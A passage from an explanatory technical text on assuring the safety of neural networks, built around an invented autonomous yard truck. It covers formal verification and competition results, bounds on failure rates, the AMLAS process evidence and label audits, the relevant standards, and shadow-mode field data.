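Splitting the region at 0 solves the problem. For $x$ from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so $y$ is also at most 1. Together, the two cases prove that $y$ is at most 1 in the whole region. The bound is exact because $y = 1$ at $x = 1$.

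Bound propagation calculates ranges step by step, and branch and bound splits a region wherever the bounds are too loose. Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. For $x$ between −1 and 1, for instance, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the line $(x+1)/2$, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding these two lines cancels the $x$ and shows, without any split, that $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most 1. In a larger network, the lines leave some slack at every neuron, and the slack builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier still has to split.

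Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, but incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true one. A complete method always ends with a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time and memory. Branch and bound is complete for networks of this kind because once it fixes whether each neuron is at zero or above it, only linear arithmetic remains. However, a network with 300 such neurons has $2^{300}$ combinations of these states, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a practical verifier has to settle large groups of them at once.

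### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, and used it to check ten properties of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The system uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and outputs five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished.

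The annual competition still uses these networks. It checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. In 2026 three tools solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A counterexample shows that some situation in the region leads to an output that the property forbids, but it doesn't show how often aircraft get into that situation.

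*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in 2025. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters in largest network | Time limit per instance | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
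|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes (average) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

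In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. Almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without them the share is 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Proving a property therefore appears to be harder than finding a counterexample, and most proofs appear to need the splitting that branch and bound provides.

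The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle a network. The VGG-16 problems start with changes to a single pixel, a region small enough to make even a huge network manageable. The vision transformers have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters, but they contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the winning verifier failed to solve more than a third of their instances.

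The fraction of instances solved also depends on how the instances were chosen, and for several of the sets the proposers removed images that a quick method could already verify. A more useful figure for a safety case is certified accuracy, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves the same answer throughout the surrounding box. The competition report gives it for six networks that Kaulen had trained to be easy to verify, each with 10,000 test images and up to 1,000 seconds per image. One of these networks classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Its accuracy was 83.5%, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% for boxes with a half-width of 2/255. For boxes four times as wide, a network of the same design had an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

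Some proofs are missing because the verifier ran out of time. A wider version of the first network classified more images correctly (85.4%), but its certified accuracy was lower (60.3%). The verifier timed out on 14.3% of images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. With unlimited time, either network might have the higher certified accuracy.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

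Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result in the main track. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. These counts combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs, which are much more dangerous. An invalid counterexample does little harm, because anyone can run the network on it and see that the network doesn't violate the property, but a false proof can put a dangerous network into service. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. SobolBox, by contrast, reports that a property holds when a search of sampled inputs has found no violation, and its developer calls these results unsound.

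The competition has no list of correct answers for most problems. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organisers run the counterexample and accept it if it works. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, so the published number of errors is a minimum.

Two problem sets make false proofs easier to catch. In one, Edoardo Manino turned 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks. The team behind α,β-CROWN built the other, SoundnessBench, by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error and NeuralSAT made eight.

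The vision transformers are the opposite case. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the winner reported 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the proposers had removed the images for which an extensive search had found one, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have handled these networks better, but the absence of recorded errors on this set is weak evidence for that, especially as ACT made ten errors on other sets.

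For the truck, an engineer could run two verifiers and accept only the proofs on which they agree. This helps less if the verifiers share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, use the same bound-propagation library. An assessor would also ask how each verifier was developed. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, solved 3,108 instances without a recorded error, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A better safeguard would be a verifier that writes out its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

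### What a proof takes for granted

Even a correct verifier can be used to prove the wrong property. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input, which is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore use a stricter property, astuteness, which requires the answer to be both constant and correct throughout the region.

This requires every input in the region to have the same right answer. Suppose the truck's camera takes a picture of an empty gap between two trailers at dusk. A person crouching there in dark clothes might change each pixel by less than 0.05. A box of half-width 0.05 around the empty picture would then also contain the picture with the person in it. If the verifier proves that the network reports a clear path for the whole box, it has proved that the network will miss this person, yet the team might still record the result as a success.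 Tests are open to the same doubt, because they also rely on people's labels for the right answers.

The region may also leave out changes that matter in use. When a person takes one step to the side, many pixels change completely, and no small box around the first image contains the second. Some of the competition's problems are meant to represent real changes instead. In one set, a camera moves or turns, but only by distances on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and angles on the order of a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. The winner solved 99 of the 100 instances in that set.

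Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network under test, so that the verifier works with the generator's few inputs rather than with pixels. In one set of verification problems, the generator takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The network under test estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to be proved is that the estimate is close to the chosen value. α,β-CROWN proved the property for eight of the 21 instances and found counterexamples for twelve. A team could use the same method for a person at any distance between three and five metres from the truck, which is much closer to what the owner wants to know. The proof would cover only the pictures that the generator can draw.

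The arithmetic in the proof must also match the arithmetic on the truck's computer. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding gives 1. A network whose two scores are almost equal might therefore give one answer in the proof and another on the truck. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers introduced a rule for such borderline cases in 2026. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but a tool that claimed a proof loses none.

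Finally, the network in the proof may differ from the one in use. The object detection problems replace most of a well-known detector with a much smaller network, and check its raw outputs. The vision transformers have fewer layers than usual and a simpler way of rescaling values between them. These simplifications are reasonable in a competition, but a safety case needs a proof about the network that will run on the truck. The safety case also has to cover what happens before the network receives an image. If the truck's software crops, shrinks and compresses each picture, a change of 0.02 at the camera may become a larger or smaller change at the network's input.

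### From proved regions to a failure rate

A proof about one region says nothing by itself about how often the network fails. Zhao and colleagues make the connection by adding up all the proved regions. Let $V$ be the set of inputs for which a verifier has proved the network's answer right, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of the operational profile that lies outside $V$. The sum that defines the pfd then splits into two parts:

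$$\text{pfd} = \underbrace{\sum_{x \in V} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\}\, O_p(x)}_{=\,0} + \underbrace{\sum_{x \notin V} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\}\, O_p(x)}_{\leq\, \epsilon} \;\leq\; \epsilon.$$

The first part is zero because the network makes no mistakes in $V$. The second is largest if the network gets every remaining input wrong. For example, the only input might be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the verifier might have proved the answer right on twelve non-overlapping intervals of length 0.08. These cover 96% of the range, so the pfd is at most 4%.

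The bound holds only if the assumptions behind the proofs are true. Zhao and colleagues name two in particular, that the verifier is correct and that every input near a labelled one has the same label. An assessor who has confidence $\theta$ in all of the assumptions can claim

$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \leq \epsilon) = \theta,$$

and can use this as a starting belief when operating experience comes in.

How to choose $\theta$ is an open problem. One suggestion is to collect statistics on the reliability of verifiers. The competition gives a rough figure, since its winner had one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones. If one in 3,165 of the winner's proofs were false, and false proofs were no more common in busy parts of the profile than elsewhere, they could add about 0.0003 on average to the truck's pfd, almost a third of the 1 in 1,000 that the owner allows. The real rate could be higher or lower,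 because the competition's problems aren't a random sample and the winner's one incorrect result may not have been a false proof.

For images, the greater difficulty is $\epsilon$. A standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 dimensions. Suppose a verifier proves the right answer in a box of half-width 0.1 around every one of them. Each box is 0.2 wide in each dimension, so even if no two boxes overlap, their total share of the space of possible images is at most

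$$60{,}000 \times 0.2^{784} \approx 10^{-543}.$$

If every possible image were equally likely, $\epsilon$ would be practically 1, and the bound on the failure rate would be uninformative. Wider boxes would hardly help. Even with a half-width of 0.45, where each box spans nine tenths of every pixel's range, the boxes together would cover only about $10^{-31}$ of the space.

This calculation treats all possible images as equally likely, although almost all of them look like static and no camera will ever take them. Zhao and colleagues assume equal probabilities only to illustrate the idea and say that other profiles can be used instead. But using the real profile doesn't make the bound useful for the truck. Two photographs of the same person taken a second apart will differ by more than 0.1 in some pixels, for instance where the edge of a dark jacket has moved across pale concrete, so a new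 image almost never falls into a box around an old one.

The team can check this by taking 1,000 fresh demands from the yard and counting how many fall into a proved box. If none do, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the boxes cover less than 0.3% of the profile, so the bound on the pfd is no better than 99.7%. To show in the same way that $\epsilon$ is at most 1 in 1,000, the team would need 2,995 fresh demands that all fall into proved boxes. An ordinary test without failures needs the same number. The only difference is that the team would not have to label the demands, since each box already has a label.

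The bound can work very well for networks with few inputs. If a network has five inputs between 0 and 1, as ACAS Xu does after rescaling, 3,125 boxes of half-width 0.1 fill the input space. At 116 seconds per box, a verifier would need about four days to check them all, and it could split any box where the proof failed. This approach suits a design that Zhao and colleagues mention, in which a simpler classifier takes over whenever the main one is unsure, because the simpler classifier can be small enough to verify.

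The team can also use proofs for images without covering the whole input space. It draws 2,995 random demands, checks that the network gets each one right, and proves that its answer stays right in a box around each. If every check and proof succeeds, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 demands has a wrong answer anywhere in its box. This limit on the pfd is the same as from testing alone, but it also holds if dirt on the lens or electrical noise shifts every pixel slightly. This is hard to achieve because all 2,995 proofs have to succeed. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66% would support a limit of roughly 34%, although its error rate on ordinary test images is about 16%. The truck's network has an easier task with only two answers, but it would need a certified accuracy of at least 99.9%.

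### Dividing the input space into cells

A region that a verifier can't prove may still contain very few failures, and the coverage bound counts it as if it contained nothing else. Dong and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing treatment with an estimate. They consider it more useful to know what share of a region the network gets wrong than whether it gets any of it wrong, since every practical application accepts some risk. They divide the input space into cells, and estimate for each cell $i$ its share of the operational profile, $w_i$, and the network's error rate inside it, $\lambda_i$. The overall probability of a wrong answer is the weighted sum

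$$\lambda = \sum_{i} w_i \lambda_i.$$

The earlier table for the yard uses the same sum, over three kinds of demand instead of cells. If only dangerous errors count, $\lambda$ is the pfd.

The first step is to make the cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell have the same right answer. The method measures the smallest distance between two data points with different labels and chooses a cell size below it. The second step estimates each cell's weight from a set of operational data, by spreading each data point into a smooth bump and adding up the bumps. The third step draws random inputs from each cell and counts the network's errors. If a cell contains data, the labels determine its right answer. If those labels conflict, the method assumes an error rate of 100% in that cell. If a cell contains no data, the method treats the network's most frequent answer there as right.

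Dong and colleagues tried this on three artificial problems in which each input is a point in a square.

| Problem | Number of cells | Error on test data | Average error over cells | Weighted estimate $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

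In the main example, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because it gives more weight to common inputs, and the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

The error rate on the test data is almost four times $\lambda$ in the main example and almost ten times $\lambda$ with sparse data, although it estimates the same quantity if the test data follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the networks' robustness. Another likely reason is the treatment of empty cells. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and the method records no errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would fit the larger gap in that case. Missing these errors is a serious weakness in a safety case, because a network is most likely to be wrong where there are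 no data.

The confidence limits published by Dong and colleagues also don't match the variances they list. For the main example, they give a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.88%. The formula produces the published limit only if the square root is left out. Either the variance column actually contains standard deviations, or the limits are much too low.

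For images, the input space has far too many cells to examine. Dong and colleagues therefore first train a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds an approximate image from them. They estimate the profile in this smaller space, turn points from it back into images, and examine a random selection of boxes around those images. They did this for handwritten digits, with eight numbers per image, and for CIFAR-10, with sixteen. They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real wheeled robot that has to recognise five traffic signs. For the underwater vehicle, eight numbers replace the 196,608 in each colour image, and the rebuilt images keep the objects but blur the background. The estimates stabilised as the number of boxes grew, but this shows only that more boxes of the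 same kind wouldn't change them much. All the boxes lie around images rebuilt from the existing data, so scenes that nobody recorded don't affect the result.

Formal proofs can be used in this scheme, but they contribute very little for images. If a verifier proves the network correct on 80% of a cell, a cautious team can set the cell's error rate to 20%, the unproved share. (Dong and colleagues write that the rate should be the proved share, which must be a mistake.) Dong and colleagues also note that proved regions are usually smaller than their cells. In 784 dimensions, a proved box that is 95% as wide as the cell fills only about $3 \times 10^{-18}$ of it, so the cautious error rate is practically 100%. For images, the scheme therefore relies on random sampling inside the cells.

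The sampling assumes that all inputs in a cell are equally likely, which in effect adds independent random noise to every pixel. A shadow or a wet lens changes neighbouring pixels together, so a network could withstand almost all random noise and still fail in shadow or rain. The method also assumes, among other things, that the data follow the operational profile and that the errors in the separate estimates are independent. Dong and colleagues concede that the data may not follow the operational profile, since developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of input for training.

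A network can become more robust and still fail more often, as results for adversarial training show. This method trains a network on deliberately disturbed images to make it more robust. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the estimated $\lambda$ but raised the error on ordinary test images from 8.5% to 16.3%, so which network is safer depends on whether the images in service will be clean or noisy. For the wheeled robot, adversarial training reduced average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a more robust network less reliable.

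## Process evidence: records of data, training and development

Testing and formal verification examine the finished network, whereas process evidence consists of the records a team keeps while making it, such as the initial requirements, where each image came from, who labelled it, and why the engineers kept one trained version and dropped another. This evidence of safety is indirect because, although the records may show that the yard truck's team worked carefully, an assessor still has to infer that careful work produced a network that rarely misses a person.

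Records of data and method are weak evidence that a particular network meets its requirements, because training starts from random numbers and a team that repeats the same process gets a different network each time. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a development in which one process yields many distinct networks with the same records, and only some of them meet the requirements.

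Process records are often more useful for checking other evidence. Suppose the truck's network handles 2,995 test demands without a miss, which would support the owner's claim of a pfd of at most 1 in 1,000. The data records then show that 30% of the test images were also in the training set, which the test score alone could not reveal. If the network memorised the answers to those images, only about 2,100 demands count, and the limit on the pfd rises to 1.4 in 1,000.

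### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for producing these records during development and arranging them into a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram of claims with blanks that the team fills in with its own documents. The table's last column gives an invented defect for the truck.

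| Stage | Main artefacts | Claim they support | Defect they could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the network; descriptions of the system and its environment | The network meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated environment | The description of the yard leaves out night work |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements; results of validating them | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the original ones | A target for average accuracy that a network could meet while missing most crouching people |
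| 3. Data management | Data requirements; three datasets; a log of how the team made them | The data are good enough to train and check the network | Hardly any images show heavy rain |
| 4. Model learning | Development log; internal test results | The team chose and trained the network soundly | The log gives no reason for replacing one version with another |
| 5. Verification | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The network meets its requirements on inputs that the developers never used | The network misses people once fog passes a certain density |
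| 6. Deployment | Log of deployment assumptions; integration test results | The network still meets its requirements on the real hardware and in use | The truck's computer stores the weights less precisely, and the network misses people it used to detect |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical stop-sign detector. In stage 1 they require it to detect stop signs in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. It is unclear whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all the frames taken together. If it applies to all the frames together, and each of 20 signs appears in the same number of frames, a detector could meet the requirement by detecting 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. The car would then drive past the twentieth sign without stopping.

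In stage 2 they turn this requirement and two others, on false alarms and on position, into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For one kind of object, this is the area under the curve of precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds). A detector that finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms, and never finds the rest, scores exactly 0.90. It would meet the new requirement but fall short of the 95% that the requirement is meant to secure. Paterson and colleagues say that the team must show that the threshold satisfies the original requirements. Stage 2 includes a validation step for this, by expert review or simulation, and an assessor should look for its results.

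Picardi, Paterson and colleagues note in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* that programmers routinely record changes to their code, but most machine learning projects keep no such record. They want the development log in stage 4 to state what the engineers changed in each round of training, which problem they were trying to solve, and why they chose that change.

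The log also records how many versions the team tried. Suppose the team trains ten networks that each get 1% of images wrong, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each network should make about ten errors, but if they err on different images, the best of the ten will make only about 5.5 on average. If the team reports only that network's score, its error rate will appear to be about 0.55% instead of 1%. This is one reason stage 5 uses fresh data.

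Stage 6 covers changes after training. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights at lower precision, so the team has to repeat the verification on that computer. The stage also includes monitoring in use. Paterson and colleagues mention a system to support prostate cancer diagnosis, whose deployment revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The network could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

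### Relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy

Since the training data stand in for a specification, AMLAS devotes a whole stage to them and requires four properties.

Relevance means that the data resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. In the stop-sign example, the car will drive in Britain but the team's images come from Germany, so the team has to remove images of signs that British roads don't have. The images also come from a different camera than the car's, and the team argues that the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution. The truck's team would need a similar argument if it had photographed the yard from head height but the truck's camera was mounted at the bumper.

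Completeness means that the data cover the conditions that could affect the network. Paterson and colleagues list six features for the stop signs: rain, fog and the angle of glare with four values each, and ambient light, obstruction and damage with three each. They ask for images of every viable combination. There are up to 1,728, so 50 images of each would come to up to 86,400. In their hypothetical example, the team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. These make up the shortfall, but the team still has to show that the network responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

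Balance means that each class has enough examples. The stop-sign team has too few images of some wildlife warnings, so it merges them into one class. The merged class has more examples, but the network can no longer tell one animal warning from another, which is acceptable only if the car should react to all of them the same way. Picardi and colleagues also apply the idea to groups within a class. If earlier systems failed on pedestrians pushing bicycles, for instance, the training set should contain enough examples of them.

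A balanced dataset is useful for training but doesn't follow the operational profile. The verification data in stage 5 don't follow it either, because the AMLAS guidance is to include more of the difficult cases. Passing stage 5 therefore doesn't establish a network's pfd unless the team recorded how it selected each image and can weight the results.

Accuracy mainly concerns the labels. The stop-sign team requires every box drawn around a sign to contain the whole sign, even if something partly hides it, and supports this with staff training and random checks. However, the example's training record mistakenly covers partly hidden vehicles instead of signs. A reviewer who traced each requirement to its evidence would notice this error.

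### Keeping test data separate

AMLAS uses three datasets. The developers train the network on the first and use the second to compare versions of it. Picardi and colleagues want a separate assurance team to assemble the third and withhold it from the developers until the network is final.

Training and test data can overlap even when they are stored in separate files. Suppose the truck records 100 frames as it approaches a pallet, and the team randomly assigns 80 to training and 20 to testing. Every test frame then has a near-copy in the training set, although no image appears in both. The team should instead assign whole approaches, or better, whole days, to one set or the other. An assessor can check this if the team kept the date and time of each image.

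### Auditing labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, then asked people to check them. About half of those checked were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across the ten datasets, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These datasets weren't made for safety-critical use, and a careful team should do better. But if 3.3% of the test labels were wrong, even a perfect network would appear to fail more than thirty times as often as the truck's owner allows.

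A simple way to audit labels is to recheck a random sample. If the truck's team rechecks 500 labels and finds ten wrong, the error rate is about 2%, and probably between 1% and 4%. If crouching people appear in 1% of the images, the sample will contain only about five of them, so the team will learn very little about the labels that matter most. The team should audit those images separately.

The checkers may also overlook the same people as the original labellers. If two labellers work independently, their lists can be compared to estimate how many people both missed. Suppose the first finds 90 people, the second finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The first labeller has found 72 of the second's 80, or 90%. If the first labeller also found 90% of all the people in the images, there are about 100 people in total. The two lists together contain 98, so both labellers missed about two.

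This estimate assumes that the two labellers miss people independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the true number will be higher than two. Neither method helps if the labelling guide leaves out crouching people, but an assessor can find that gap by comparing the guide with the safety requirements.

### Three sources of error

Zhao and colleagues connect development work to reliability by splitting the generalisation error, the network's error rate in use, into three parts. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be all the networks that one architecture can produce with different weights, $\inf_{M \in \mathcal{C}} G_M$ the lowest error rate that any of them can approach, and $G^*$ the lowest that any method could reach from the same inputs. For a trained network $N$,

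$$G_N = \underbrace{\Big(G_N - \inf_{M \in \mathcal{C}} G_M\Big)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\Big(\inf_{M \in \mathcal{C}} G_M - G^*\Big)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{G^*}_{\text{Bayes error}}.$$

The Bayes error is zero unless identical inputs can have different right answers, for example when a dark gap between trailers looks the same with and without a person in it. The formula has to count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a truck that always braked would have zero error.

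The three parts are easier to see in an invented system with a single sensor reading $x$, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An object is in the path 98% of the time when $x$ is above 0.5, always when $x$ is between 0.20 and 0.24, and never otherwise. The team uses a classifier that reports an object whenever $x$ exceeds a threshold.

The team has 20 training readings. By chance, none lies between 0.20 and 0.24, and the highest reading without an object is 0.49. The lowest reading with an object is 0.57, so training sets the threshold midway between the two, at 0.53. The classifier gets all 20 readings right but has an error rate of 7.88% in use.

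| Part | Size | Cause in the example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | 1.00% | The path is empty for 2% of readings above 0.5 | A better or additional sensor |
| Approximation error | 4.00% | No single threshold can also catch the objects between 0.20 and 0.24 | A more flexible classifier |
| Estimation error | 2.88% | The threshold is 0.53, but the best one is 0.50 | More data or better training |

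Zhao and colleagues link each part of the error to a stage of development. Developers estimate the Bayes error when deciding whether to use a network and preparing the dataset. They reduce the approximation error by choosing a suitable architecture, and the estimation error by training well. In practice the stages overlap. In the example, collecting more readings near 0.5 would also reduce the estimation error.

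An assessor can use the split to see which records are relevant to each kind of error. A well-kept training log, for example, doesn't help if the camera can't see into the gap between trailers. But the assessor can't use the split to put numbers on the truck's errors, because nobody can calculate the lowest error that its architecture could reach, or the lowest that any method could. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that quantitatively linking most development activities to the error rate is an open challenge.

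### Can good development produce a perfect network?

For conventional software, Littlewood and Rushby introduced the idea of a "possibly perfect" program. A simple program may contain no faults. Testing can't show that it will never fail, but careful development can give an assessor some confidence that its probability of failure on demand is exactly zero. This is valuable because a program with no faults won't fail however many demands it receives, even if the mix of demands changes.

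Zhao and colleagues suggest treating networks similarly. In their view, all development work ultimately aims to reduce the approximation and estimation errors to zero, and an assessor may have some confidence that a team has done so, leaving only the Bayes error. To support this, they cite 2018 research on training methods that find the lowest possible training loss, the measure of error on the training data.

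But a network can reach the lowest training loss and still have a large estimation error. The threshold of 0.53 makes no mistakes on the training readings, yet its estimation error is 2.88%. Every threshold between 0.49 and 0.57 also makes no mistakes in training, and their estimation errors range from zero to more than 6%. A large network has far more ways to fit its training data. In the extreme case, a program could store every training image with its label and report a clear path for all other images. It would have no training error but would miss almost every person in new images.

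The argument for perfection is also weaker because engineers can't read a network the way they can read a short program. A single confirmed failure disproves perfection unless it is part of the Bayes error, and image classifiers usually make some mistakes on their test data. Perfection is more plausible for a network with only a few inputs, where a verifier can check the entire input space, but then the confidence comes from the proof rather than the development records.

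More modestly, an assessor can treat process evidence as grounds for some initial confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below a stated limit, and then update that confidence with operating experience.

### What standards require

Several standards and rules now require process evidence for machine learning, though some of them are still drafts.

| Document | What it covers | Status in October 2026 |
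|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including data, verification and an assurance argument | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for autonomous products, including their machine learning | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Learning assurance and other guidance for machine learning in aviation | Guidance; a newer version appeared in June 2026 |
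| EASA proposal 2025-07 | AI assurance, human factors and ethics in aviation | Consultation closed in March 2026; not final |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Development and assurance of aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Deferred to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |

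The rules are taking shape slowly in aviation, for example. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported at the time that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or published the second.

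The joint industry standard is also late. Slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now gives the end of December. The AI Act's dates have moved as well, after a political agreement covered in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

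In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. This includes controls on how a team collects, selects and labels data, along with robustness testing, version control, monitoring in use and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Process records are therefore only part of what EASA wants, and it warns against treating the themes of its framework as separate checklists. Similarly, Paterson and colleagues say that a team must combine AMLAS, which starts from the system's safety requirements, with standards that cover the whole system.

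### Does following a process lower failure rates?

There is little evidence for this. Paterson and colleagues list several systems to which AMLAS has been applied, including ones that recommend treatment for sepsis, brake in an emergency for pedestrians and warn of wildfires. Some of the teams published their safety cases. These examples show that teams in different fields can follow the method, but Paterson and colleagues describe no comparison of failure rates between networks made with and without it. Further case studies under way will assess qualitatively whether the method is feasible and leads to a clear safety case. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds.

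Directly comparing networks from projects with and without a good process would be expensive. Suppose 40% of networks from ordinary projects miss their safety target, and a good process cuts this to 20%. Researchers would need about 80 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and would have to test each network on thousands of demands. They would also have to assign projects to each process at random, because teams that keep good records may have more money or more experienced engineers.

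Zhao and colleagues expect assessors to rely on expert judgement and past experience, and suggest a repository of networks developed in similar ways. For the truck, such a repository might show how many earlier networks from the same supplier met their targets in service. It would help only if the supplier included the networks that failed.

Evaluating a single step takes much less work than evaluating a whole method. The truck's team could train ten networks on the original labels and ten on corrected ones, keep everything else the same, and compare their misses on one large test set with carefully checked labels. This would show whether correcting the labels reduces misses for this architecture and this yard.

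## Field data: shadow mode, operating experience and incident reports

The yard truck's team can produce test results, proofs and process records before the truck moves a trailer. Field data come from the truck's actual work, so they include scenes that nobody thought to photograph, in the proportions found in real use. How much the team can learn from them depends on how much control it gives the network.

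| Stage | Who controls the truck | What the team can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A human driver | The network's answers on real scenes | How the truck and the people around it respond to those answers |
| Supervised trial | The network, with a driver ready to take over | The effects of its braking; takeovers | What would have happened without a takeover |
| Restricted service | The network and the emergency stop, for example only by day | Behaviour without a driver | The excluded conditions |
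| Full service | The network and the emergency stop, in all permitted conditions | Real accidents and unusual scenes | Rare failures, until exposure is large; failures that nobody notices |

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a person drives while a computer records the network's outputs without acting on them. A wrong output therefore harms nobody, so the team can start testing early.

The drawback is that the network's outputs never affect how the truck moves. Suppose the network outputs "not clear" ten metres before a pallet, but the driver steers around it without slowing down. All later images come from the driver's route, so the team can't tell whether the network would have stopped the truck in time, or what it would have done afterwards. Shadow mode also can't reveal a fault like the golf cart's failure to speed up again after braking, because nothing carries out the network's commands.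 Workers may also behave differently around a truck when they can see a driver in the cab.

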